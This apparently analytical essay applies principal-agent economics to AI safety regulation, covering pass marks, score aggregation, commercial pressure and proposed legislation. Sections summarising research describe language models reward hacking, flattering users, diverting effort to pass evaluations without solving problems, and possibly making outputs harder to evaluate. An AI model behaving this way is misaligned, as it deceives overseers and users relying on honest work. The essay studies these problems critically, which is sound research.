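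In a 1974 result that Gibbons describes, James Mirrlees showed that a pass mark can outperform any linear reward. The principal sets the pass mark low enough that a diligent agent almost always passes, and penalizes failure severely. The agent then bears little risk but still works hard to avoid failing. The result depends on the agent choosing its effort once. An agent that can watch its progress has a reason to stop at the pass mark, like the salesperson with a monthly target.

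A threshold does not correct a distorted measure either. With f = (1, 3), g = (3, 1) and no noise, the cheapest way to reach a score of 6 is to do 1.8 units of task 1 and 0.6 of task 2, which is the same work the best slope produces. A pass mark of 6 therefore achieves 36% of the ideal gain, and a stricter mark of 10 achieves 20%. Models that treat safety as one quantity cannot show this loss. For example, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies where a regulator should set minimum safety levels for a general-purpose developer and for a specialist that adapts its technology, but it gives each system a single safety level.

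### The same theory applied to the trained model

Developers have a measurement problem of their own. They train a model by rewarding outputs that score well under some evaluation, such as human ratings or a reward model (a second AI system that predicts those ratings). In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang treat the designer as principal and the trained model as agent, and argue that distortion is inevitable. They start from five axioms, which they say no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

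1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation compresses them into fewer dimensions.
3. The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has a limited amount of effort to divide.
5. When a model can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because pairs of tools can interact.

Their first proposition is that the model puts less effort than the designer wants into every dimension the evaluation omits, so the result is worse than the ideal. The second is that, for AI agents (models that act through tools), the share of dimensions the evaluation covers falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Distortion then eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage.

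The first conclusion does not follow from the axioms. Suppose an evaluation adds up every dimension using the designer's own weights and reports one number. It compresses many dimensions into one, as the second axiom requires, but a model that maximises it does exactly what the designer wants. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by arguing that a single score lets the model improve in only one direction and leaves all others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the right one, as with g = (2, 6) above.

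The proof also assumes that the model's objective weights measured dimensions by a blend of the evaluation's weights and the designer's true weights, and unmeasured dimensions by only a reduced version of the true weights. The first proposition is correct given that assumption and a fixed budget of effort. The assumption is often realistic, since nobody knows how to write down everything a designer wants. But it is a claim about particular evaluations that researchers can check, and it doesn't follow merely from evaluations being finite.

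The second proposition has a gap as well. The axioms and the spending limit do imply that coverage falls, but showing that distortion rises also requires a proof that less coverage always means more distortion, which the first proposition doesn't supply. As a counterexample, suppose that all dimensions matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the model follows the evaluation and the designer's wishes in equal parts. If the evaluation gives each covered dimension three times its true weight, the model achieves 80% of the ideal value at 20% coverage but 96% at 1% coverage, because the evaluation then draws effort towards fewer dimensions. If the evaluation's total weight instead stays the same as coverage shrinks, each covered dimension counts for far more, and the model achieves only 26% at 1% coverage. More tools may well make distortion worse, but that depends on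 how strongly training rewards the dimensions the evaluation covers.

Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, which is the weight a model effectively gives a dimension divided by the dimension's true weight. They use it to explain sycophancy, in which a model flatters users because raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would. They treat any measured dimension with an index above 1 as getting too much effort, but with a fixed budget such a dimension can get too little. If three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 5, 1.1 and 0.5, and quality again grows with the square root of effort, the middle one gets under 5% of the effort instead of a third. The index is more useful for comparing dimensions of equal value than as a cutoff.

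The paper's last step is a conjecture, labeled as unproven, that beyond some level of capability a model would gain more by making its outputs harder to evaluate than by improving them. The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model more tools and testing whether quality falls on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

### Two layers of measurement

Regulation by score would put one principal-agent problem on top of another. The regulator's measure shapes what the developer works on, and the developer's measure shapes what the model does. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) discusses a similar pair of problems described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is between people, and standard management techniques can address it. The second is between people and a superintelligent AI, and would need new techniques.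 But a principal-agent problem between people and an AI can arise without superintelligence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) identifies one wherever a model's specified objective differs from what people want from it.

Errors in the two layers can add up. Suppose the regulator's test is 30 degrees away from true safety, which by itself would allow 75% of the ideal gain, and the developer's training reward is 30 degrees away from the test. If both err in the same direction, the model ends up 60 degrees from true safety and the gain falls to 25% of the ideal. If they err in opposite directions, the errors cancel, but a developer under pressure to pass has little reason to correct for the test's omissions. It is more likely to add test-like cases to its training, which would carry those omissions into the model.

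The lower layer is easier to inspect in one respect, because a developer can often calculate how strongly its reward model responds to each feature of an output, while a regulator cannot look up how much a company cares about security. Wang and Huang propose doing this calculation before release, ranking the dimensions by distortion and watching the worst ones more closely. The developer would still have to estimate the true weights from experts or users, and the ranking would omit any dimension that nobody listed. Looking for missing dimensions is also unmeasured safety work, so a strong reward for the official score could give developers less reason to do it.

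## Using several alignment measures at once

A regulator whose test leaves out part of what matters can add more tests. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that few manufacturers pay workers by the piece, and that those that do often check quality carefully as well. For an AI regulator, the result depends on what the extra tests cover and how the rule combines their scores.

### The equal-compensation principle

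If an agent divides its effort freely among tasks, each task must pay the same at the margin, or the agent will put no effort into those that pay less. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call this the equal-compensation principle in their 1992 textbook, *Economics, Organization and Management*.

To derive it, return to the remodelling example, where the cost depends only on total hours. A developer in that position chooses t1 and t2 to maximise:

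a1·t1 + a2·t2 − C(t1 + t2)

Here a1 and a2 are the rewards per hour. Moving an hour from task 2 to task 1 leaves the cost unchanged and adds a1 − a2 to the reward. If a1 is higher, the developer moves all the hours to task 1. To get both tasks done, the regulator has to make a1 equal to a2. If no test covers task 2, a2 is zero and a1 has to be zero too, which is why the homeowner does best with a fixed wage.

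Suppose a staff-month earns 3 units of regulatory credit on an honesty test and 2 on a test of resistance to attack. If those rates stayed constant, the developer would put everyone on honesty. But returns usually fall as a team runs out of easy faults to fix. If each staff-month on a test lowers the credit from the next one by 0.1 units, then after 10 staff-months on honesty, the next would earn 2 units on either test. A developer with 30 staff-months would give 20 to honesty and 10 to attack resistance, at which point another staff-month on either would earn 1 unit.

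Giving two tests equal weight doesn't give the developer an equal incentive to improve on both, because gaining a point may take less effort on one than on the other. To equalize the incentives, a regulator would need to know how much effort a point takes on each test, and the developer knows that better than anyone.

### When extra measures correct the mix

In the earlier example of a distorted score, the two tasks added f = (1, 3) to safety and g = (3, 1) to the score, and the best reward achieved 36% of the ideal gain. Now add a measure that responds only to task 2, h = (0, 1). If the regulator pays 1/3 for each point on the old score and 8/3 for each point on the new one, the combined reward is:

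(1/3)·(3, 1) + (8/3)·(0, 1) = (1, 3)

The developer does the ideal mix of 1 unit of task 1 and 3 units of task 2. It scores 6 and 3 and earns 2 + 8 = 10, which is what its work is worth to the public.

The general condition is that some weighted sum of the measures equals f, or in mathematical terms, that f lies in the span of the measures. This always holds when there are as many independent measures as tasks, and it can hold with fewer. In 1994, Feltham and Xie worked out the best weights for any number of measures. If the measures are the columns of a matrix Y, the weights are (YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀf, which give the achievable mix of work closest to f. The share of the ideal gain is again the squared cosine of the angle between that mix and f. Suppose a third task, internal security, is worth 3 per unit and affects neither test. The regulator can then achieve at most 10/19 of the ideal gain, or about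 53%, with the two measures.

Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, applies this condition to a management tool that sets financial results beside other indicators, such as customer satisfaction. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if no change in the agent's work can move one measure while leaving the others and the true value untouched. The paper's main proposition is that a balanced set can achieve the ideal when the agent is risk-neutral. This holds if the set also meets Budde's separate condition of minimality, under which no measure is just a combination of the others. Every measure then has a non-zero weight, and dropping any of them loses part of the gain. Without minimality, the proposition can fail. For example, two copies of a worthless test are balanced, since whatever moves one moves the other, but rewarding them produces nothing of value.

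Adding a test that is too similar to the old one also causes trouble. Suppose the regulator adds a test with the sensitivities (2, 1) instead of (0, 1). The span condition still holds, but the weights that reproduce f are −5 on the old test and 8 on the new one. The law would have to penalise good results on the old test, which is no more practical than the negative slope in the earlier example. If the regulator rules out negative weights, the best it can do is drop the old test and reward the new one alone, which achieves 50% of the ideal. In practice, f has to lie between the measures, so at least one must favour the neglected task even more heavily than safety requires.

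Noise complicates the choice of weights if the developer dislikes risk. In the example with h = (0, 1), suppose the new measure is noisy enough that r·s² is 1, while the old one has no noise. The weights of 1/3 and 8/3 still produce the ideal mix, but the large weight on the noisy measure exposes the developer to so much risk that the net gain is only 29% of the ideal. Scaling both weights down in proportion raises this to 58%. The best weights, about 0.47 and 1.26, raise it to 66%, although they distort the mix to 1.4 units of task 1 to 1.7 of task 2. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2009) shows more generally that enough informative measures can produce undistorted effort, but that aiming for it is best only if the same weights also make the overall evaluation as precise as possible. *Balancing Performance Measures* (Datar, Kulp and Lambert, 2001) shows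 that a measure that becomes more sensitive to the agent's work does not necessarily deserve more weight, even if it reflects the principal's goal perfectly.

Good measures also cost money to develop. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) considers a cashier who has to scan items and be warm to customers. It concludes that an employer with limited resources for assessment should divide them according to how strongly the cashier is tempted to shirk each task. By the same logic, a regulator would spend its testing budget on the work developers most want to skip, even if other work is easier to test.

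A regulator could also pay someone else to find new measures. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele 2007) compares a principal who invests in new measures directly with one who hires a supervisor to obtain them. Hiring a supervisor tends to be better when the freely available measures are badly distorted and the supervisor's evaluations are precise. But the principal can't observe how hard the supervisor works to find measures, so the supervisor has an incentive problem too. Hiring outside AI assessors would raise the same problem.

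### The effect on work that stays unmeasured

When measured work earns more credit, a developer gives up more by spending time on anything else. The developer with 30 staff-months in the earlier example might value internal security for its own sake at 0.5 units of credit per staff-month. If only the honesty test is in force, it works on honesty until another staff-month there would earn just 0.5 units. It reaches that point after 25 staff-months and spends the other 5 on security.

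Now the regulator adds the test of resistance to attack. The developer spends 20 staff-months on honesty and 10 on attack resistance, and the last staff-month on each yields 1 unit. Security gets nothing because it still yields only 0.5. Both official scores may look healthy, and the developer cares about security as much as before. It would need 45 staff-months in total, instead of 30, before it went back to spending 5 on security.

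A change at the University of Rochester's business school fits this pattern. According to Thiele, the school, like most, had promoted staff mainly on their research because teaching is harder to quantify. In the early 1990s it gave teaching more weight in its evaluations and rewards. Teaching quality improved significantly and research output declined. This is one school before and after one reform, and its leaders may have thought the exchange worthwhile. They could also see how much research they were giving up, because research was easy to count, whereas a regulator would have no such figure for unmeasured safety work.

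Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing tasks by how easy they are to measure. In their model, an employer with two workers should give one the most measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. Neither worker then has to split their time between the two kinds of work. A regulator could apply this by requiring developers to keep a security or research group whose budget doesn't depend on test results. The separation would be incomplete, because the same executives would still appoint the group's leaders and set the launch date.

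### Ways of combining scores

Suppose a developer's model scores 86 on honesty, 80 on refusing misuse and 71 on resistance to attack. One staff-month of work can add 3 points to the honesty score, 2 to the misuse score or 1 to the attack score. The table shows how to win approval with the fewest staff-months under four rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Where the effort goes | Staff-months | Final scores |
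|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Average of at least 82 | Honesty | 3 | 95, 80, 71 |
| Minimum | Lowest score at least 80 | Attack resistance | 9 | 86, 80, 80 |
| Separate gates | At least 85, 82 and 75 | Misuse (1) and attack resistance (4) | 5 | 86, 82, 75 |
| Panel | Officials satisfied by all three | Whatever officials seem to care about | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Under a weighted sum, a developer spends its next staff-month wherever it earns the most credit, and the developer in the table passes without improving its worst score. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the balanced scorecard, similarly worried that bonus formulas can pay a manager well for exceeding a few targets and missing the rest. They proposed paying only when every critical measure clears a threshold. Budde finds no theoretical support for their worry if the measures are balanced and the weights are optimal,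 because any mismatch between pay and performance is then due only to luck. Those conditions are hard for alignment tests to meet. The average in the table uses equal weights, which nobody derived from the value of the work.

Under a minimum rule, the developer spends the next staff-month on its lowest score, even if progress there is slow. Once that score catches up with another, the developer has to raise both together. If the only reward is approval, requiring a minimum of 80 is the same as setting a gate of 80 on every test. The two rules differ when rewards keep rising with the lowest score, because a gate adds no reward for improvement beyond 80.

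If a developer must meet a separate threshold on each measure, it will work only on the scores below their thresholds, because it has no regulatory reason to improve the others. If it cannot meet one of the thresholds, it has no regulatory reason to improve any score.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a rule of this kind for AI systems in particular settings, such as a hospital. Each system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and a regulator would approve it only if every score cleared its threshold. The definitions of risk and third-party effects describe amounts of harm, so those two scales would have to be reversed for the rule to make sense. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to clear the threshold. A developer whose score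 was just above the threshold could then benefit from running more tests to narrow the interval, without changing the system. Saparning would allow weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses. For national security systems, a regulator could rank the scores so that control and auditability came first, and developers would put their effort into those two until they were secure.

Saparning defends gates by analogy with aviation, where a mechanically sound aircraft may not fly if its paperwork is deficient. The analogy works well for protections where one failure can defeat the rest, such as a model's refusals and the security of its weights. It is weaker for harms that add up. A developer that could prevent many frauds with a month's work on misuse shouldn't have to spend that month slightly improving its score on a rarer, milder fault.

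Each added gate also gives a developer another chance to fail through bad luck. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the pass mark is 90, a developer that expects to score 92 passes one test 84% of the time. If it has to pass five such tests and luck is independent across them, its chance of passing them all falls to 42%. To get back to 84%, it would have to raise its expected score on all five to about 93.7, which would take staff from unmeasured work. If the five scores were averaged instead, good and bad luck would partly cancel, and a developer that expects to score 92 on each test would pass 99% of the time.

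When officials use their judgment to assess a panel of scores, the developer will spend its next month of staff time on whatever it expects to impress them. That could include security or caution, which no formula rewards, but officials may also fall back on the familiar numbers. Budde cites a 2003 field study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer of a large financial services company that let its managers decide how to weight the measures in a balanced scorecard. The managers put most of the weight on financial measures, contrary to the scorecard's purpose.

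Incentive schemes can also combine formulas with judgment. In Budde's example, a contract based on the only measure a court could verify achieves 90% of the ideal gain. A discretionary bonus can make up the rest, and it needs to be only a tenth as large as one that had to motivate all the work. Employees have more reason to trust a promise of a small bonus, because the employer gains less by breaking it.

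### Who chooses the weights

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Gasser and co-authors in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues for "metrics pluralism", a set of measures that each cover one aspect of a system and act as checks on one another. A single score hides trade-offs, because it may rise when a model becomes safer even if its decisions become harder to explain. For an automated hiring system, the essay recommends separate figures for how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up on new kinds of applicants. These goals often conflict, and listing them separately is meant to make judgment more disciplined without replacing it.

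Yoo's *Sufficient Aggregation of Performance Measures* supports the point about hidden information by showing that, to keep everything the original measures reveal about an agent's work, a summary needs at least as many figures as the agent has tasks. Officials deciding where to inspect next should therefore want the separate scores.

But a decision to approve or refuse a model still combines many figures into one answer, so someone has to judge how much each matters. The weights of 1/3 and 8/3 were right only because f was (1, 3), and nobody could have learned f from either test. Setting a gate requires the same kind of judgment. Raising the attack gate in the table from 75 to 80 would double the developer's work from 5 staff-months to 10, so whoever sets the gate is deciding how much attack resistance is worth. If the decision is left to officials, they still weigh the measures, but implicitly.

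This objection is correct, but it counts against single scores at least as much, and rough weights can be good enough. Suppose the measures g and h have no noise, and a regulator wrongly believes the two tasks are equally valuable, at 2 per unit each. It would achieve 80% of the ideal gain with both measures and 32% with g alone. If it had the values backwards and believed f to be (3, 1), it would achieve 20% either way. In general, when the measures let a regulator produce any mix it wants, the gain it loses is half the squared distance between the values it believes and the true values. A small error therefore loses little, but doubling the error quadruples the loss.

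Saparning would have regulators write down every decision rule and keep each version, so that nobody could adjust the weights after seeing a result. Security engineers and other outsiders could then argue about the weights before a developer's product depended on them.

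## Commercial pressure and the case for weak regulatory incentives

The remodeller on a fixed wage divides the hours as the homeowner asks because no part of the work pays better than another. Customers and investors, however, reward an AI developer for building capable models and releasing them before its rivals do. If a regulator stops rewarding measured safety work for fear of distorting it, the market will still reward capability, and the developer may put less effort into all safety work.

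Holmstrom and Milgrom address a similar problem when they compare employees with independent contractors. An employee works with assets that belong to the firm, so the firm can keep every incentive weak and ask for a sensible mix of work. A contractor keeps the return on its own assets, so the best contract must reward other work strongly or the contractor will neglect it. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. An AI developer is more like the franchisee because it owns the profits from its models. Regulatory incentives therefore shouldn't be weak merely because some safety work is unmeasured.

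### Adding capability work to the model

Take the earlier two-task example, with measured safety work t1 and unmeasured safety work t2, and add capability work t3, for which the market pays m per unit. Suppose each pair of tasks competes equally. The developer has its own reasons to do some safety work, but does capability work only for the money. Its cost is:

C = ½(t1² + t2² + t3²) + 0.5·(t1·t2 + t1·t3 + t2·t3) − (t1 + t2)

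It maximises a·t1 + m·t3 − C, where a is still the reward for measured safety. As long as it does some of all three tasks, the solution is:

t1 = 1 + 1.5a − 0.5m

t2 = 1 − 0.5a − 0.5m

t3 = 1.5m − 1 − 0.5a

If a formula gives a negative number, the developer drops that task and adjusts the others.

| Market return m | Reward a | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
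| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

When the market return is 1, the reward draws equal amounts of effort from unmeasured safety and capability. When the return is 2, the market has already driven out unmeasured safety work, so the reward draws effort only from capability. When it is 3, a reward of 0.5 has no effect because capability work still pays better, and developers would do safety work only if the reward were stronger.

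The best reward for measured safety work therefore rises with the market return on capability. Suppose unmeasured safety is worth twice as much as measured safety, and customers pay what capability is worth to the public. The best reward was zero with no capability work in the model. It is 1/3 when the market return is 1, and 1, the full value of measured work, when the return is 2. If the market pays 2 for capability that is worth only 1 to the public, perhaps because outsiders bear some of the risk, the best reward is 1.5. Developers do some safety work that nobody pays them for, so the rows with no safety work are extreme cases. But stronger commercial pressure still leaves less unmeasured safety work for a test to displace.

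These results also depend on which tasks compete. Let k12 be the interaction between measured and unmeasured safety work, and k13 and k23 their respective interactions with capability work. If the developer does some of all three tasks, rewarding measured safety reduces unmeasured safety only when k12 is greater than k13·k23. Suppose the two safety tasks don't compete with each other but both compete with capability work for computing time, so that k12 is zero and k13 and k23 are both 0.5. An extra unit of reward for measured safety then adds 1.5 units of measured safety and removes 1 unit of capability work, which frees enough computing time to add 0.5 units of unmeasured safety.

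The opposite happens if the tests reward behavior that also helps the product, such as following instructions reliably. With k13 at −0.5 instead, the same extra reward adds one unit of capability work, which reduces unmeasured safety work by 0.5 units. A regulator should therefore worry more about displacement when its tests overlap with what customers already want. It should also worry more just before a launch, when staff are scarce and k12 is large.

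### Restricting the competing activity

A principal can also get an agent to do more of a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this using an employee who is tempted to do personal business during working hours. The employer can ban an activity but can't limit how long the employee spends on it. For example, a ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

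Suppose an hour of work is worth 2 to the employer. A side activity is worth 3 an hour to the employee at first, but this rate falls by 1 with each hour spent on it. An employee who earns a commission of 1.5 an hour on the employer's work will stop the side activity after 1.5 hours. The employee gains 3.375 from it, more than the 3 that work would have produced in the same time, so the employer should allow it. With a commission of 0.5, the employee continues for 2.5 hours and gains 4.375, less than the 5 that work would have produced, so the employer should ban it.

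When the measure of performance is noisier, a high commission is riskier for the employee, so the employer should lower the commission and ban more side activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to performance that is hard to measure. They also show that the employer should ban activities that attract too much of the employee's time, even if they are worth more than others it allows.

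In the three-task example, suppose the market return is 2 and unmeasured safety is again worth twice as much as measured safety. The combined gain is 2 with no regulation and 2.67 with the best reward for measured safety. Limiting capability work to 0.5 units, with no reward for measured safety, raises the gain to 2.75. With that limit in place, the best reward for measured safety is again zero. Weak rewards can therefore be right for a developer under strong commercial pressure if the regulator also limits the work that the market rewards too heavily.

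Any limit between 0 and 1 does at least as well as the best reward, so the regulator doesn't have to find the perfect limit. But this result relies on the developer's own concern for safety. Without that concern, a company that had to do less capability work would spend less and put none of the savings into safety.

A release gate is only partly a restriction of this kind. If approval depends on a score, the gate strongly rewards measured safety, and the market determines the strength of that reward because passing is more valuable when the model is more profitable. In the example, requiring 1.33 units of measured safety before release leads the developer to do the same work as a reward of 1 would, and in both cases it does no work on unmeasured safety. The developer also remains free to keep building capability before release and to use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

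The draft SAFE AI Act would address both gaps. Its sponsors released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

The draft would also let CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as a floor that states could build on, so a state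 might set tighter limits.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning partly supports limits on the pace of AI development, because much of the safety work that competes with capability work is hard to measure. But these limits would restrict how much of an activity a company does, and their model assumes that such restrictions are harder to enforce than a complete ban. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but companies can partly escape them by finding more efficient training methods. Limits on capability growth require a measure of capability, and a developer near its limit would benefit if its model did badly on the test.

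Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new AI regulation, raises a related problem of definition in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving the process that produces better AI) would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He thinks it more practical, at least in principle, to require an evaluation of internal models before companies use them to develop successors, but asks who would set the criteria. The draft Act would give that job to the government, though officials would still need a workable definition.

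Some people in the industry want limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, cite an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back. Such a requirement would restrict his own company. Support from a leading developer is useful evidence that the commercial pressure is real, but a leader could also benefit from rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up.

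An employer's ban works because the employee can't send someone else to do the forbidden activity, but a national limit on AI leaves foreign developers free to continue. Lifland and colleagues, who call their proposals tentative, reply that a US limit would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable and the technology they could steal would be less advanced. This reply is more convincing for companies that follow the American leaders than for any that could take the lead themselves.

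### How far the market itself restrains misalignment

Commercial pressure can also favour safety. A business loses money when its AI system works on the wrong task, so it has a reason to prefer systems that do what it intends. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models how far prices can help. In the model, the AI system is the agent and the company that uses it is the principal. The system divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. Its objective includes both the company's expected profit and the system's score on the unauthorised task. The company knows this but cannot directly control how the system uses the capacity.

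Diversion to the unauthorised task leaves fewer useful AI services, so companies want fewer workers to use alongside them. Because the number of workers is fixed, wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the system a reason to divert less.

A shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that higher total diversion raises the probability, q, of an event that leaves everyone with a fraction, ρ, of their income. The expected share of profit that owners keep is 1 − q + ρ·q. If ρ is 0.4, raising q from 10% to 50% lowers that share from 94% to 70%. The score from the unauthorised task keeps its full value to the system, so diversion becomes more attractive and the risk rises further. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion, whereas only one outcome is possible if q is fixed.

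Individual companies ignore their effect on wages and on the shared risk, so they can install too much AI capacity. Under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off. That supports limits on inputs, but in a second version of the model, with two industries, a limit in the wrong place can do harm. In a numerical example, expanding AI capacity in the consumer-device industry makes software relatively scarce. Software prices rise, software companies' AI systems do more useful work, and total diversion falls. A small charge on AI capacity therefore raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other.

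Pinter also lets owners pay for verification that reduces diversion. If every company verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification still raises welfare under the model's conditions. A regulator that asks developers to spend some of their capability budget on safety is asking for a similar shift.

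Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values to estimate the size of these effects. Their central estimates produced a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their adverse scenarios allowed much larger losses. The values are guesses that AI models made about AI models, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory. The theoretical result is more useful here: the market gives companies a reason to prevent misalignment that reduces their own profits, but too little reason to prevent losses that others share.

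### Dividing the work between people

Giving the easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people also protects unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this division from a model with two identical workers and many small tasks. The workers should not share responsibility for any task, because each would then bear some of the risk from the task's noisy measure. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should also have less work.

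A separate safety group with a protected budget would also need pay and promotions that don't depend on test scores or launch dates. Its members could then study a strange result for six months without losing a bonus. But a budget rule guarantees only spending, so a company under pressure could still assign its weakest researchers to the group or count ordinary product work as safety research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can group tasks freely and reward each worker directly. They acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated, such as working quickly and working carefully on the same product. A company can hire a separate team to look for faults, but it can't give that team sole responsibility for security when every engineer handles sensitive files. It can delegate decisions to delay a launch only if the team has the authority to stop one. The developer's executives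 would still control both the team and the rest of the staff.

Outside research avoids some of these problems. Governments could pay universities or independent institutes to study questions that developers neglect, perhaps with money from a levy on the developers. The researchers' income would then not depend on a model's score or its release. But they would need access to unreleased models and training records, and they would lack some of the knowledge of the people who trained the model, who often know best where to look for faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design leaves out such benefits of having the same people do related tasks.

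The draft SAFE AI Act would compromise between internal and external evaluation by placing government evaluators inside companies. These evaluators could pursue a worrying result without risking their own bonuses. Developers might respond by checking less themselves and relying on the evaluators to find problems.

### Safety standards for more than one company

A similar problem arises when two companies share responsibility for one product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general-purpose developer builds a model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount of safety added. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

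Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. (The paper also lets them bargain over the split.) Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, so final safety is 1 and each earns a profit of 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.8. The general-purpose developer can add no safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. Its profit rises to 0.8, the specialist's falls to 0.16, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 has this effect. In the paper's own illustration, which has three specialists and includes performance as well as safety, a minimum for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three uses.

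Safety requirements for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the general-purpose model must reach a safety level of 1 and the finished product a level of 2, each company adds 1 unit and earns a profit of 1, which is more than it would earn without regulation. The product is also twice as safe. Neither company would choose this on its own, because each pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the extra revenue. Under the rules, each company can count on the other to do its share.

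This is an argument against one kind of weak regulation, a low minimum safety standard that applies only to the company closest to the user. Enforcing a strong minimum still requires a way to measure safety, and the paper assumes that regulators can observe safety and penalise every violation.

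## Why a score may stop predicting safety once the law depends on it

Models with high alignment scores may have caused fewer serious incidents in the past, but developers produced those scores when little depended on them. The pattern may not hold once a law gives developers a reason to raise their scores.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem from macroeconomic policy. In the early 1970s, forecasters used large statistical models to compare policies. They estimated from past data how households and firms behaved, then simulated a new policy assuming that this behaviour would stay the same. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such simulations could not show what the policy would do, because the estimates summarise decisions that people made under the old policy, and people who understand the new one will decide differently.

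In the models Lucas criticised, next year's economy is F(y, x, θ, e), where y is the economy's present state, x is what the government does, e is chance, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that analysts estimate from past data. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule in force. Analysts can therefore use data from a period under one rule to estimate θ only for that rule.

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high. A business that sees its own price rise can't tell at once whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more. Suppose inflation averages 2% and each point above that raises output by half a percent. Analysts will find output 1% above normal in years of 4% inflation, and the government may decide to aim for 4% every year. Businesses then come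 to expect 4% and stop mistaking it for stronger demand, so output returns to normal, even though nobody has cheated and the original statistics were correct.

A change in policy can also make a relation stronger. A company that expects a tax credit for investment to end soon has a reason to invest earlier, but economists had evaluated the credit as though companies expected it to be permanent. For a credit that was typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as under that assumption, though allowing for delays in investment would probably lower the figure. The critique therefore implies that relations change with policy, but not that they always weaken. If a law led developers to run alignment tests more carefully, scores could become better predictors of safety.

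The Lucas critique applies even to models that forecast well. Lucas accepted that the economic models of the time did so over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. Similarly, an alignment test could rank this month's AI models correctly and still poorly predict what developers will do once they have to meet a pass mark.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls telling a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when officials try to use it for control. The remark was a joke, but evidence supported it. Central banks had begun to target measures of the money supply, and predictive relationships seemed to break down most for the measures they had chosen. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent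 Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), reports a comparison by Andersen of several developed countries. In each country, the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the other measures.

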